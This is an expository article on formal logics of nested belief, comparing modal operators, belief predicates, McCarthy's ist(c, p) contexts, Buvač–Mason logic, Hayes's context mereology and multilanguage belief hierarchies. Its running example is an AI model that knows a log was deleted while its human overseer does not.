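# Context logics and nested beliefs in AI systems

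## Beliefs about beliefs, and what a formalism must do with them

A nested belief is a belief about some agent's belief. If Ann believes that it will rain, Bob's belief that she expects rain is nested, and so is any belief Ann has about Bob's belief. Context logics are formal systems from artificial-intelligence research that represent nested beliefs by giving each point of view a local theory, with its own language, facts and inference, and by stating rules that carry information between the theories. Logicians also represent nested beliefs with modal operators, which attach "a believes that" to a sentence; belief predicates, which apply to the name of a sentence; and layered languages, in which no language can refer to its own sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the modern study of epistemic logic to Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951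 and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962).

People act on what they believe, so predicting their actions requires some model of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) names two main uncertainties a player in a game faces: what the others will do and what they are thinking. Simi (2017), in the lecture slides *AI Fundamentals*, gives the same reason for building models of other agents' mental states into software that has to negotiate or coordinate. An AI assistant under human supervision has the same need to model its users and overseers. It may attribute to them beliefs that it considers false, and beliefs about the assistant itself. Whether a logic can represent all this without contradiction depends a good deal on how it expresses "believes".

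### The deleted log

Someone deletes a log file from a server. An AI assistant, A, sees it happen. A's human overseer, O, does not, and goes on believing that the log is intact. A knows that O did not see the deletion. The beliefs in play are these:

- A believes that the log is gone.
- O believes that the log is intact.
- A believes that O believes that the log is intact.
- O, who has no inkling of a deletion, believes that A believes that the log is intact.

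O is wrong twice, once about the log and once about A. A is right both times.

Psychologists know this structure as the Sally-Anne task, which Baron-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 1985. As *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) describes it, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to her own box, and Sally comes back. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble and where it really is. Most children under three answer the first question with the box, although Sally still thinks the marble is in her basket. Psychologists call this a first-order false-belief task, whereas *BeliefNest* (2025), which presents a simulator with a separate simulated world for each viewpoint, counts the observer's own belief as first-order and the observer's belief about Sally's belief as second-order.

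A does not observe O's belief and has to infer it. O believed earlier that the log was intact and has seen no evidence against it, so O still believes it. The last step needs an extra premise that is easy to overlook, which *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013) calls a "principle of inertia": a belief persists over time unless the agent comes to believe the contrary. The premise is reasonable but fallible, since a colleague may have phoned O with the news.

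### Why one set of sentences fails

A single list of sentences, the simplest way to store all this, would fail because it would contain both "the log is gone", from A, and "the log is intact", from O. Classical logic derives every sentence from a contradictory pair, so the list would imply every prediction and its opposite. Removing either sentence would lose information A needs. Without O's sentence, A cannot foresee that O will promise the log to an auditor, and without its own, A will look for a file that no longer exists.

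A natural repair is to label O's sentence as O's with an ordinary two-place relation, Believes(O, Intact(log)). First-order logic, the standard logic of predicates and quantifiers, does not allow this. A relation's arguments must be terms (expressions that stand for things), and "Intact(log)" is a sentence. If a programmer declares it a term anyway, the rule that equals may replace equals applies inside it and gives wrong results about beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* sets out the standard case. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, but she does not know that he is Clark Kent, her colleague at the newspaper. By substitution, Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly, which most people would call false.

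Accepting the conclusion would make some believers count as irrational when they only lack information. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, in *Propositional Attitude Reports*, Lois believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not. Substitution would then have her believe a proposition and its negation, when all she lacks is the fact that Superman is Clark Kent. The same problem arises with the log. Suppose that the deleted log is also file 7 in a backup index that O has never read. O believes that the log is intact, but it does not follow that O has any belief that O would express as "file 7 is intact".

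Logicians call a position in a sentence referentially transparent if swapping equal terms there never changes the sentence's truth, and referentially opaque otherwise. Whether belief reports are opaque is disputed, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the cautious phrase "(apparent) substitution-failure". Ordinary speech allows some substitutions that the Lois example seems to rule out. Jane may point at Clark Kent and truly report that Lois believes he is strong, even though "he" is Jane's way of picking him out, not Lois's. Forbidding all substitution would therefore be too crude, and a usable record of O's beliefs has to show whose vocabulary it uses.

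Simi lists three ways to represent beliefs. The first turns propositions into terms, which keeps the substitution problem. The second stores them as quoted strings, which avoids that problem but does not explain how a string relates to the fact it describes. The third goes outside first-order logic by adding a modal operator.

### The belief operator and possible worlds

Like negation, a belief operator turns a sentence φ into a new sentence, B_a φ, which means "agent a believes that φ". Since B_a φ is also a sentence, another operator can be applied to it. If d means "the log is gone", the four beliefs in the story are B_A d, B_O ¬d, B_A B_O ¬d and B_O B_A ¬d.

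The usual interpretation of belief goes back to Hintikka, and logicians now state it using Kripke models. A Kripke model has a set of possible worlds, a record of which basic sentences are true in each, and a set of arrows between worlds for each agent. An arrow for agent a from world w to world v means that a considers v possible at w. The sentence B_a φ (agent a believes φ) is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world that a considers possible at w.

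Two worlds are enough to model the log. In world 1, the actual world, d is true, and in world 2 it is false. A's arrows lead from each world back to itself, and O's arrows lead from both worlds to world 2. At world 1, A considers only world 1 possible, so B_A d holds. O considers only world 2 possible, so B_O ¬d holds. Because B_O ¬d is true at the only world A considers possible, B_A B_O ¬d also holds. At world 2, the only world O considers possible, A would consider only world 2 possible, so B_A ¬d is true there and B_O B_A ¬d holds at world 1.

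Conditions on the arrows correspond to axioms about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic gives these pairs:

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | beliefs are closed under implication | none |
| D | ¬B(contradiction) | beliefs are consistent | at least one arrow leaves every world |
| T | Bφ → φ | whatever the agent believes is true | every world has an arrow to itself |
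| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | positive introspection | if x leads to y and y to z, x leads to z |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | negative introspection | if x leads to y and to z, y leads to z |

Logicians add to these axioms the rule of necessitation: if φ is a theorem of the system, so is Bφ. Axiom T suits knowledge but not belief. In the log model, it fails for O at world 1, which has no O-arrow to itself. The system with K, D, 4, 5 and necessitation is called KD45, and it is the common choice for belief. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) explains that researchers who rejected S5, the usual logic of knowledge, wanted to allow an agent to have false beliefs. Both agents in the two-world model satisfy KD45. Of the two introspection axioms, the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen objected to 4 for belief, and Simi calls 5 problematic.

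Because of introspection, A can believe some truths about O that O cannot believe. One example is "the log is gone and O does not believe it", d ∧ ¬B_O d, which is true and which A believes. If O believed it, O would believe d and, by axiom 4, believe that O believes d. O would also believe the second half, that O does not believe d, and axiom D rules out this contradiction. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) calls a formula unbelievable, relative to a set of axioms, when no model of those axioms has a state where the agent believes it. KD45 thus allows O to be wrong about the log and about A, but not about O's own beliefs.

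Modeling ignorance about another agent's beliefs takes more worlds. Suppose that O also finds out about the deletion but cannot tell whether A knows. The model then needs three worlds. The log is gone in the first two, but A knows this only in the first. The log is intact in the third, which A cannot rule out in the second. The first two worlds have the same files on the server and differ only in what A knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no fixed, finite number of worlds is enough for every such case, because some statement about higher-order information will always need more.

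The operator also handles the Lois example correctly, because "Superman" and "Clark Kent" may refer to different men in the worlds she considers possible, so substitution fails inside her beliefs. Logically equivalent sentences remain interchangeable, though, because an agent believes every theorem of the logic and every logical consequence of what it believes, a property called logical omniscience. If φ → ψ is a theorem, then B(φ → ψ) is a theorem by necessitation, and so Bφ → Bψ is a theorem by K. Hintikka recognised in 1962 that this does not match ordinary speech, since a person who knows p may fail to see that p entails q. The same idealisation affects nested beliefs, because if A's model of O obeys these rules, A credits O with conclusions that O has never drawn.

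One response is to read the operator as implicit belief, meaning whatever follows from the beliefs that the agent actually holds. In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, Lorini (2018) separates implicit from explicit belief by giving each agent a list of explicit beliefs, which need not contain their consequences, and computing the accessible worlds from the lists. He objects that Kripke models include the worlds an agent considers possible without any account of where they come from. This objection is serious for an engineer, because an assistant's memory contains something like Lorini's lists and nothing like a set of worlds. Other logics instead limit what the agent can infer.

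### Operator or predicate

"O believes that the log is intact" can also be parsed by treating belief as a predicate instead of an operator. Halbach (2020), in *Modal Predicates*, explains the choice with necessity. "It is necessary that" can be an operator that combines with the sentence "water is H2O", or "is necessary" can be a predicate that applies to what "that water is H2O" names. As a predicate, belief relates O to a named object, written Bel(O, ⌜¬d⌝), where the corner marks form a name of the sentence inside them. Belief predicates can also be nested, so B_A B_O ¬d becomes Bel(A, ⌜Bel(O, ⌜¬d⌝)⌝). Halbach considers translation from operators to predicates technically straightforward under suitable assumptions, and the reverse harder.

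A belief predicate accepts variables, so "O has some false belief" can be written as ∃x(Bel(O, x) ∧ ¬True(x)). With a belief operator, the string "B_O x" is as ill-formed as "¬x", because an operator needs a sentence and x stands for an object. An operator can still describe one error at a time. *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance* (2024) studies an operator W, where Wφ means that the agent believes φ and φ is false, but someone has to supply the φ. An assistant that sees O acting oddly, and suspects a mistake without knowing which, has no φ to supply. The bare operator language also cannot express trust in everything someone says. *On the Soundness of Bealer's Logics* (2020) gives the pattern: whatever x believes is true; x believes that A; so it is true that A. The first premise quantifies over everything x believes, which the bare operator language cannot do.

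Halbach reviews replies available to defenders of the operator. They can express "whatever O believes is true" by asserting every instance of B_O φ → φ, one for each sentence, but they cannot negate this infinite collection to get "O has some false belief". Alternatively, they can add variables that take the place of whole sentences and write ∃P(B_O P ∧ ¬P), which does express the claim. Halbach worries that, until someone specifies the semantics, such variables are hard to tell from ordinary ones with a predicate attached. If P ranges over sets of possible worlds, as in a common version, logically equivalent sentences count as the same belief, and the problem of omniscience returns.

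Treating belief as a predicate also creates two problems. The first is deciding what sort of object a belief is about. Halbach cites Saul Kripke's example of a man who assents to "Londres est jolie" but rejects "London is pretty", which is hard to explain if beliefs are about propositions independent of language. Sentences avoid that difficulty and suit a machine that stores text. The second and more serious problem is the risk of paradox once a language can name its own sentences.

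### Four demands

The log story asks four things of any formalism.

1. It must keep viewpoints apart. A's "gone" and O's "intact" both need a place, and so do the names under which each of them knows the file.
2. It must allow inference across viewpoints. A reasons from what O has seen to what O believes, and from there to what O will tell the auditor. Sealed compartments would satisfy the first demand and be useless.
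3. It must allow ignorance and error at every depth. If the colleague did phone, B_A B_O ¬d is true while B_O ¬d is false, and the mistake is now A's. A may also have no idea whether O has checked the disk since, and the formalism should not force A to pick an answer.
4. It must stay consistent. Agents may disagree with each other and with the facts, but the theory that describes them must not prove a contradiction.

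The operator with possible worlds does well on the first three demands as long as the agents are perfect reasoners, and the two-world model proves that KD45 is consistent. But the bare operator cannot represent A believing that O is mistaken about something when A doesn't know what it is. A belief predicate can represent this, but it risks failing the fourth demand.

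## Contexts as objects: the ist(c, p) notation

John McCarthy turned to contexts because AI programs lacked generality. Programmers often had to redesign part of a program to make a minor addition to the cases it handled. One of his examples was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, and the patient would die of diarrhoea long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN's rules depended on assumptions about the rest of the patient's care, but the program did not represent those assumptions.

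McCarthy proposed making such assumptions explicit in his Turing Award lecture, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), by treating contexts as objects that formulas can name and quantify over. In *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), he writes ist(c, p) for "proposition p is true in context c". He took this notation from R. V. Guha, who had built it into Cyc, a very large database of common-sense knowledge. McCarthy gives examples of contexts rather than a definition. Holmes is a detective with no wife in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, but a married Supreme Court justice in the context of U.S. legal history. A context can also leave some questions unanswered. The maiden name of Holmes's mother is Jackson in the legal context but has no value in the context of the stories.

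Every ist formula belongs to some outer context. McCarthy writes c′: ist(c, p) when ist(c, p) holds in c′, and c′ can itself sit inside another context, and so on indefinitely. He considers this infinite regress harmless. A program always works in some implicit outermost context, c0, where it states p without qualification. To relax an assumption of c0, such as the gravitational field that words like "on" and "above" presuppose, it can move to a new context around c0 and rewrite p there as ist(c0, p). McCarthy thinks ordinary first-order logic could suffice while the outermost context stays fixed. Leaving that context seems to require principles that connect sentences with statements of their truth, like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white".

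### Entering, leaving and lifting

A program that has c0: ist(c, p) may enter c and write p there without the ist. It can then reason inside c by ordinary logic. If it derives q, it may leave c and write ist(c, q) in c0. McCarthy compares entering a context to making an assumption in a proof, and leaving it to discharging the assumption. In their revision of the paper for Aliseda, van Glabbeek and Westerståhl's *Computing Natural Language* (1998), McCarthy and Saša Buvač compare entering and leaving to pushing an item onto a stack and popping it off, because the program must always return to the context it came from.

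Entering and leaving do not carry facts between separate contexts. For that McCarthy uses lifting axioms, formulas that relate what is true in one context to what is true in another. His example concerns toy blocks. A context called above-theory contains a timeless law: if x is on y, then x is above y. Another context, c, describes blocks that move, so its predicates take a third argument for the situation s. For each situation s there is also a context c1(s), which describes s in the timeless vocabulary. The lifting axioms in c do two jobs:

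- They translate between vocabularies: on(x, y, s) is equivalent to ist(c1(s), on(x, y)), and likewise for "above".
- They import the law: for every p and s, if ist(above-theory, p), then ist(c1(s), p).

Suppose that a red block r is on a green block g in situation S0. The program can now derive that r is above g in S0:

1. c: on(r, g, S0), the given fact.
2. c: ist(c1(S0), on(r, g)), by translation.
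3. c1(S0): on(r, g), by entering c1(S0).
4. c1(S0): on(r, g) → above(r, g), by importing the law.
5. c1(S0): above(r, g), from steps 3 and 4.
6. c: ist(c1(S0), above(r, g)), by leaving c1(S0).
7. c: above(r, g, S0), by translation.

Step 4 uses a variable, p, that stands for a whole sentence. In first-order logic p would have to be a term, and so would any ist formula inside another ist. McCarthy mentions several technical repairs, finds disadvantages in all of them, and puts off the choice. He cares more about preserving the derivation than about which logic permits it. He therefore leaves open whether ist is an operator or a predicate, and the risk of paradox depends on which it is.

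### Guha's microtheories

Guha developed the idea in his Stanford dissertation, *Contexts: A Formalization and Some Applications* (1991), because Cyc, a database of common sense, had to combine theories that rest on different simplifications. He divided the knowledge into microtheories, each a theory of a limited domain with its own axioms and vocabulary. A single vocabulary expressive enough for every purpose would make searches very large and the database hard to keep consistent. According to Cyc's glossary entry *Microtheory*, a microtheory is a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions, and each assertion belongs to exactly one microtheory.

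Guha also made lifting work by default. Unless something indicates otherwise, a term means the same in both contexts and a formula passes between them unchanged. This saves a lot of work, but McCarthy gives an example where it would fail. The U.S. Air Force and General Electric both keep prices for the same jet engines, but with different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. A program that compares the prices needs a third context, whose language can record what each price includes, and lifting rules that translate both databases into it. The default is also risky for beliefs, since it would let A lift "file 7 is intact" into O's context just because file 7 is the log.

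Guha's formalism allows any depth of nesting, but Cyc used only two levels, the microtheories and a default outer level that held the lifting rules. Cyc's developers later judged the 1989–91 work inadequate because it took too much work to do any nontrivial lifting, to spell out each context's assumptions, and to put every assertion in the right place. Their experience with thousands of contexts is evidence that the notation is usable at scale, but not that it works for beliefs about beliefs.

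### Buvač and Mason's logic

In *Propositional Logic of Context*, Buvač and Mason (1993) gave ist a precise syntax and semantics. They treat it as a modality, like the belief operator B_a, with one operator for each context. Each context also has its own vocabulary, the set of basic sentences that are meaningful in it. In *Quantificational Logic of Context*, Buvač (1996) added terms and quantifiers for contexts. Since ist still attaches to a formula in that system, the language can quantify over believers but not over what they believe, so it cannot express "O has some false belief".

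The propositional logic evaluates formulas at finite sequences of contexts. For example, the sequence AO stands for O's context as viewed from A's. *On the difference between bridge rules and lifting axioms* (Bouquet and Serafini, 2003) reprints the definitions from a 1995 version of the system. A model gives each sequence a set of truth assignments, which represent the states of affairs that are possible in that context. An assignment may be partial, so "file 7 is intact" can lack a truth value in O's context. The formula ist(κ, φ) is true at a sequence s exactly when φ is true under every assignment that the model gives to sκ, which is s with κ added at the end.

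The axioms and rules are as follows, where each axiom holds at every sequence:

| Name | Axiom or rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PL | every instance of a propositional tautology | each context obeys classical logic |
| K | ist(κ, φ → ψ) → (ist(κ, φ) → ist(κ, ψ)) | what holds in a context is closed under implication |
| Δ | ist(κ₁, ist(κ₂, φ) ∨ ψ) → ist(κ₁, ist(κ₂, φ)) ∨ ist(κ₁, ψ) | if "φ holds in κ₂, or ψ" holds in κ₁, then one of the two alternatives holds in κ₁ |
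| MP | from φ and φ → ψ at s, infer ψ at s | modus ponens |
| CS | from φ at sκ, infer ist(κ, φ) at s | context switching: a theorem of the inner context becomes an ist theorem one level out |

Buvač and Mason proved that their system is sound (every provable formula is valid) and complete (every valid formula is provable). A formula is valid if it is true in every model whose vocabularies cover it.

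Under this definition of validity, the separate vocabularies have little effect on which formulas are valid. Bouquet and Serafini show that a formula is valid exactly when it is true in all models where every context has the complete vocabulary. They observe that without vocabularies, the system is the basic modal logic K, with one operator per context, plus Δ. Its theorems are therefore those of an ordinary logic of several belief operators, without axioms for consistency or introspection, plus those that Δ adds.

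### Believers as contexts

Let each agent be a context, and let d again mean "the log is gone". The four beliefs in the log story become ist(A, d), ist(O, ¬d), ist(A, ist(O, ¬d)) and ist(O, ist(A, ¬d)). All four are true in a model where d is true under the only assignment for A and false under the only assignment for each of O, AO and OA. If a colleague phones O with the news, d becomes true at O but stays false at AO. A is now wrong about O, but there is no contradiction because the model stores O's beliefs separately from A's beliefs about them.

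Some versions of the logic don't allow one agent to wrongly attribute a belief to another. Bouchard's *Contextual Logic and Epistemic Contexts* lists Buvač's 1996 axioms, including Flat: ist(κ₂, ist(κ₁, φ)) → ist(κ₁, φ). If κ₂ represents A's beliefs and κ₁ represents O's, this means that O believes whatever A thinks O believes. Bouchard keeps the axiom because his contexts represent standards of knowledge, such as perception or logical proof, that apply to all agents. He notes that he would have to drop it if contexts varied with agents' attitudes.

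The formula ist(A, p) records a belief but not the reasons for it. McCarthy treats those reasons as part of a person's state of mind, so he suggests keeping sentences of the form believe(p, because …) in an outer context. To reason with p, the program enters an inner context where p appears without its reasons, and it must attach suitable reasons to any conclusion it brings back out. In the log story, A could store "O believes that the log is intact, because O did not see the deletion and nobody has told O". If A then learned of the phone call, A would know which belief to withdraw.

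### A cannot be undecided about O

An agent in this logic can be undecided about ordinary facts. If some of the assignments for A make d true and others make it false, neither ist(A, d) nor ist(A, ¬d) holds. The logic does not allow A the same uncertainty about O's beliefs, as a short proof shows:

1. ist(O, d) ∨ ¬ist(O, d) is a tautology, so PL gives it at the sequence A.
2. By CS, ist(A, ist(O, d) ∨ ¬ist(O, d)).
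3. By Δ, ist(A, ist(O, d)) ∨ ist(A, ¬ist(O, d)).

So A either believes that O believes the log is gone or believes that O does not believe this. A can believe that O is undecided about the log, but cannot be unsure whether O is undecided. The semantics gives the same result, because the truth of ist(O, d) at A depends only on the assignments for AO and is therefore the same under every assignment for A.

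Besides forcing answers, Δ distorts conditional reasoning. Suppose that A believes "if the colleague phoned, O believes that the log is gone", and has no idea whether the colleague phoned. The conditional is equivalent to "O believes that the log is gone, or the colleague did not phone". Δ requires A to believe one of these two alternatives. Since A does not believe that the colleague did not phone, A must believe that O believes that the log is gone. An assistant that reasoned this way would conclude that its overseer had heard about the deletion merely because the colleague might have phoned.

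Bouchard reports that Buvač called the axiom Δ "contextual omniscience". The axiom is reasonable for a library of microtheories, where it is settled whether an assertion follows from a given microtheory. Believers, however, have to infer each other's beliefs from partial evidence.

Making the assistant the outermost context avoids part of the problem. Its own beliefs are then unqualified sentences, and its axioms may prove neither ist(O, d) nor ¬ist(O, d). But the problem returns when the assistant models what O thinks about the assistant. If O has discovered the deletion and cannot tell whether A knows, the assistant needs to deny both ist(O, ist(A, d)) and ist(O, ¬ist(A, d)), but the logic proves that one of them is true. Possible worlds can represent this case. Dropping Δ would fix the problem, but Bouquet and Serafini observe that the remaining theorems are just those of the modal logic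 K.

### "False in" and "not true in"

If p means "the log is intact", ist(O, ¬p) means that O believes the log is not intact, while ¬ist(O, p) means only that O does not believe it is. If O has no view, only the second is true. In *Context Mereology*, Hayes (2007) examines when a connective such as "not" can be moved from inside ist to outside without changing the meaning. He defines a weaker notion, wist(c, p), as ¬ist(c, ¬p). If contexts are periods of time, ist means "throughout" and wist means "at some time during". A traveller who says "On April 30 I was in seven states" is using wist. For that day, wist can be true of "the traveller is in Texas" and of "the traveller is in Mississippi", but not of the traveller being in both at once.

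Hayes shows that, under six axioms, every context amounts to a set of atomic contexts, or points, where the difference between "false in" and "not true in" disappears. The axioms are:

1. ist(c, p ∧ q) holds exactly when ist(c, p) and ist(c, q) both do.
2. No contradiction is true in a context.
3. Contexts have parts, and parthood is a partial order.
4. Whatever is true in a context is true in all its parts.
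5. wist(c, p) holds exactly when c has a part d with ist(d, p).
6. If c is not part of d, some proposition is true in d and not in c.

Hayes's construction starts with any context and takes the propositions one by one. By axiom 2, p and ¬p cannot both be true in a context c, so at least one of wist(c, p) and wist(c, ¬p) holds. By axiom 5, some part of c then settles p. Whenever the smallest context so far leaves the next proposition open, Hayes extends the chain with a part of that context that settles it. The resulting chain of ever smaller contexts, which he calls a point, settles every proposition in the limit. At a point, ¬p is true exactly when p is not true. In an ordinary context c, ist(c, p) means that p is true at every point inside c, and wist(c, p) means that p is true at some point inside c.

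So ist(c, ¬p) always implies ¬ist(c, p), but the converse can fail unless c behaves like a point. Buvač and Mason's truth assignments play much the same role as Hayes's points, except that Hayes derives his points while Buvač and Mason stipulate their assignments. Hayes's axioms also do not imply Δ. If "O believes that the log is gone" counts as a proposition, it can be true at some points of A's context and false at others, and A is then undecided about whether O believes this.

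Hayes's axioms apply less clearly to belief. Axiom 5 can fail even for time, if the only contexts are intervals of positive length and p is true at irrational instants and false at rational ones. Every interval then contains instants when p is true, but p is not true throughout any interval. Adding single instants as contexts repairs this case, but a state of belief has no obvious part that corresponds to an instant or even to a shorter interval. Hayes doubts that "psychological" contexts have parts in the sense his axioms need. Axiom 2 is also controversial for these contexts, since people can hold inconsistent beliefs, though he points out that classical logic can do little with an inconsistent context beyond recording it. He concludes that no single idea of context is useful for every purpose, and that each kind of context needs its own axioms.

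## Chains of belief contexts and the rules that connect them

Buvač and Mason's logic has an axiom that prevents A from being undecided about what O believes. Without that axiom, the logic is just the modal logic K. In *Multilanguage hierarchical logics*, Giunchiglia and Serafini (1994) instead gave each context its own first-order language, with names for the sentences of the context below it. They proposed the resulting "multilanguage systems" as an alternative to modal logics for both provability and belief. These systems treat belief as a predicate, but they don't need a single language for describing everyone's beliefs.

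### One context for each chain

Every finite chain of agents has a belief context. The empty chain, ε, holds the facts as the person describing the situation sees them. The chain A holds what A believes, AO holds what A thinks O believes, and AOA holds what A thinks O thinks A believes. A label in front of each sentence shows its context. If d again means "the log is gone", the log story takes five entries:

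- ε: d
- A: d
- O: ¬d
- AO: ¬d
- OA: ¬d

The first entry is the fact and the other four are the beliefs. They don't contradict each other, because the ordinary rules of logic apply only to sentences with the same label. More generally, *Agents as reasoners, observers or believers* (Giunchiglia, Giunchiglia and Serafini, 1995) treats an agent's beliefs as one logical theory and another agent's view of those beliefs as a separate one.

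Each language also has a predicate Bel and names for the sentences one step further in. Context A can therefore contain Bel(O, ⌜¬d⌝), where ⌜¬d⌝ names a sentence of AO. A's language has no names for its own sentences, and a later section considers whether this layering blocks self-reference. Like any belief predicate, Bel accepts variables, but to say that O has some false belief, the outer language would also need a truth predicate for the inner sentences.

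There are infinitely many chains, since AOA can be extended to AOAO and so on. But each sentence has finite depth, and each proof uses only finitely many contexts.

### The two reflection rules

Bouquet and Serafini define a bridge rule as an inference rule that leads from sentences in some contexts to a sentence in another, possibly with a condition on when it applies. For belief, two bridge rules connect each context to the next one nested inside it. Let s be any chain, and let sa be s with agent a added at the end.

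- **Reflection down:** from s: Bel(a, ⌜φ⌝), infer sa: φ.
- **Reflection up:** from sa: φ, infer s: Bel(a, ⌜φ⌝), provided that φ does not depend on any undischarged assumption made in sa or further in.

An assumption is undischarged while the conclusion still depends on it. Someone who assumes p, derives q, and then concludes "if p then q" discharges p in the last step.

The names come from work on programs that reason about their own proofs. In *Reflective Reasoning with and Between a Declarative Metatheory and the Implementation Code*, Giunchiglia and Traverso derived both rules in a system that had a logical theory of its own code. Giunchiglia, Serafini and Simpson (1992) used reflection rules to generate a metatheory from the theory it describes, then repeated the step to build a hierarchy, which they proved sound and complete for its intended semantics. Such a hierarchy becomes a hierarchy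 of belief contexts if "the theory proves" is read as "a believes".

Axiom K for belief, which Buvač and Mason had to stipulate for ist, follows from the two rules:

1. ε: Bel(O, ⌜φ → ψ⌝), assumed.
2. ε: Bel(O, ⌜φ⌝), assumed.
3. O: φ → ψ, from 1 by reflection down.
4. O: φ, from 2 by reflection down.
5. O: ψ, from 3 and 4 by modus ponens in O.
6. ε: Bel(O, ⌜ψ⌝), from 5 by reflection up.
7. ε: Bel(O, ⌜φ⌝) → Bel(O, ⌜ψ⌝), discharging 2.
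8. ε: Bel(O, ⌜φ → ψ⌝) → (Bel(O, ⌜φ⌝) → Bel(O, ⌜ψ⌝)), discharging 1.

Line 6 respects the restriction because ψ depends only on the assumptions in lines 1 and 2, which both belong to ε. K holds because O's context contains modus ponens, the rule used at line 5. A reasoner whose context lacked this rule would be weaker.

The rules handle the conditional that Buvač and Mason's logic could not. Suppose that A believes "if the colleague phoned, O believes that the log is gone", and also believes that O believes "if the log is gone, the auditor must be told". Let d stand for "the log is gone". Assume in context A that the colleague phoned. Then A: Bel(O, ⌜d⌝) follows, and reflection down gives AO: d. Modus ponens in AO yields "the auditor must be told", and reflection up gives A the conclusion that O believes this. Discharging the assumption leaves A with "if the colleague phoned, O believes that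 the auditor must be told". Because d was in AO only while the assumption held, A never had to decide whether O had heard that the log was gone.

### What goes wrong without the restriction

Suppose that O has no view on p, "the backup is complete", and that ε contains ¬Bel(O, ⌜p⌝). If reflection up applied to assumptions made in O, this proof would go through:

1. ε: ¬Bel(O, ⌜p⌝), given.
2. O: p, assumed.
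3. ε: Bel(O, ⌜p⌝), from 2 by reflection up, against the restriction.
4. ε: Bel(O, ⌜¬p⌝), because 1 and 3 contradict each other and a contradiction implies everything.
5. O: ¬p, from 4 by reflection down.
6. O: p → ¬p, discharging 2.
7. O: ¬p, from 6 by propositional logic.
8. ε: Bel(O, ⌜¬p⌝), from 7 by reflection up.

Line 8 no longer depends on anything assumed in O, so the last step is legitimate. But the proof derives "O believes not-p" from "O does not believe p". If ε also contains ¬Bel(O, ⌜¬p⌝), as it should when O has no view on p, ε is inconsistent. The unrestricted rule therefore makes ignorance impossible. This is worse than the Δ axiom, which only stopped A from being undecided about other people's beliefs.

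A supposition made inside O's context is different from something O believes. *What is Local Models Semantics?* (Ghidini and Giunchiglia, 2002) gives a semantics that makes this difference precise. Each context has a set of local models, which are states of affairs described in that context's own language, and a compatibility relation specifies which combinations of these sets can occur together.

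Their example is a box with six sectors that contains two balls. Mr. Blue looks at it from a side with two positions (left and right), and Mr. Pink from a side with three (left, centre and right). Neither can judge depth. If Blue sees only one ball, one is behind the other from his side, so Pink sees both. Likewise, if Pink sees only one, Blue sees both. Blue has three possible views and Pink has six, and these constraints leave twelve compatible pairs.

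Now suppose that Blue sees a ball on the left only, and Pink sees none in the centre. Three pairs of views fit what Blue sees, with Pink seeing balls at left and centre, left and right, or centre and right. Pink's premise rules out the two pairs with a ball in the centre, so Pink must see a ball on the left and one on the right.

Ghidini and Giunchiglia treat the premises of a conclusion in Pink's context differently depending on where they come from. A premise from Blue's context must hold in all of Blue's local models at once, while a premise from Pink's own context is checked one local model at a time. Blue and Pink each have a complete view and therefore a single local model, so the two requirements are equivalent for them. They differ for an undecided O, because p is true in some of O's local models and false in others. Line 3 of the faulty proof requires p to be true in all of O's local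 models, but line 6 discharges p as if it had been checked in one model at a time.

Bouquet and Serafini use a similar loop to show that bridge rules can prove more than lifting axioms. They take two unrestricted rules, one from 1: p to 2: q and the other from 2: q to 1: r. Neither rule adds a theorem to either context on its own. With both rules, one can prove 1: p → r by assuming p in context 1, deriving q in context 2, deriving r in context 1 and discharging p. The matching lifting axioms, ist(1, p) → ist(2, q) and ist(2, q) → ist(1, r), give only ist(1, p) → ist(1, r), which is weaker than ist(1, p → r).

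Bouquet and Serafini prove that no rule-by-rule translation into lifting axioms avoids this problem, although more complicated ist formulas can encode a whole set of bridge rules if the contexts and their vocabularies are finite. Their counterexample depends on applying a rule to an assumption that the proof later discharges. The restriction on reflection up forbids this, so the result does not show that belief contexts are more expressive than lifting axioms. They also argue on practical grounds that lifting axioms need an outer context that can describe all the others, and that such a context largely duplicates their contents.

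### How the system matches modal logic

Modal formulas translate easily into this notation. Each B_a φ becomes Bel(a, ⌜φ′⌝), where φ′ is the translation of φ, and the connectives do not change. Giunchiglia and Serafini prove that the obvious one-to-one mapping of this kind turns theorems of the most common modal logics into theorems of the corresponding multilanguage systems.

For K, the weakest of the usual modal logics, the proof is short if every context has the same basic vocabulary and classical logic. Each context then proves all tautologies and has modus ponens. The derivation above gives axiom K, and it works from any chain. For necessitation, if φ is a theorem of sa, it depends on no assumptions, so reflection up gives s: Bel(a, ⌜φ⌝).

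To see that the multilanguage system proves nothing extra in translation, read each line of a derivation as a modal formula. Suppose that AO: φ depends on α, assumed in ε, β, assumed in A, and γ, assumed in AO. Read it as

α → B_A(β → B_O(γ → φ)).

The local rules preserve theoremhood in K under this reading. Without γ, the formula is α → B_A(β → B_O φ), which is also the reading of A: Bel(O, ⌜φ⌝), so reflection up and down leave the reading unchanged. The restriction ensures that γ is absent when reflection up applies. A theorem of ε depends on no assumptions, so its reading is the original modal formula, which must be a theorem of K.

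Δ is therefore not provable here, and A can be undecided about O. It also follows that the agents are as logically omniscient as they are in Kripke models, at least when every context has all of classical logic.

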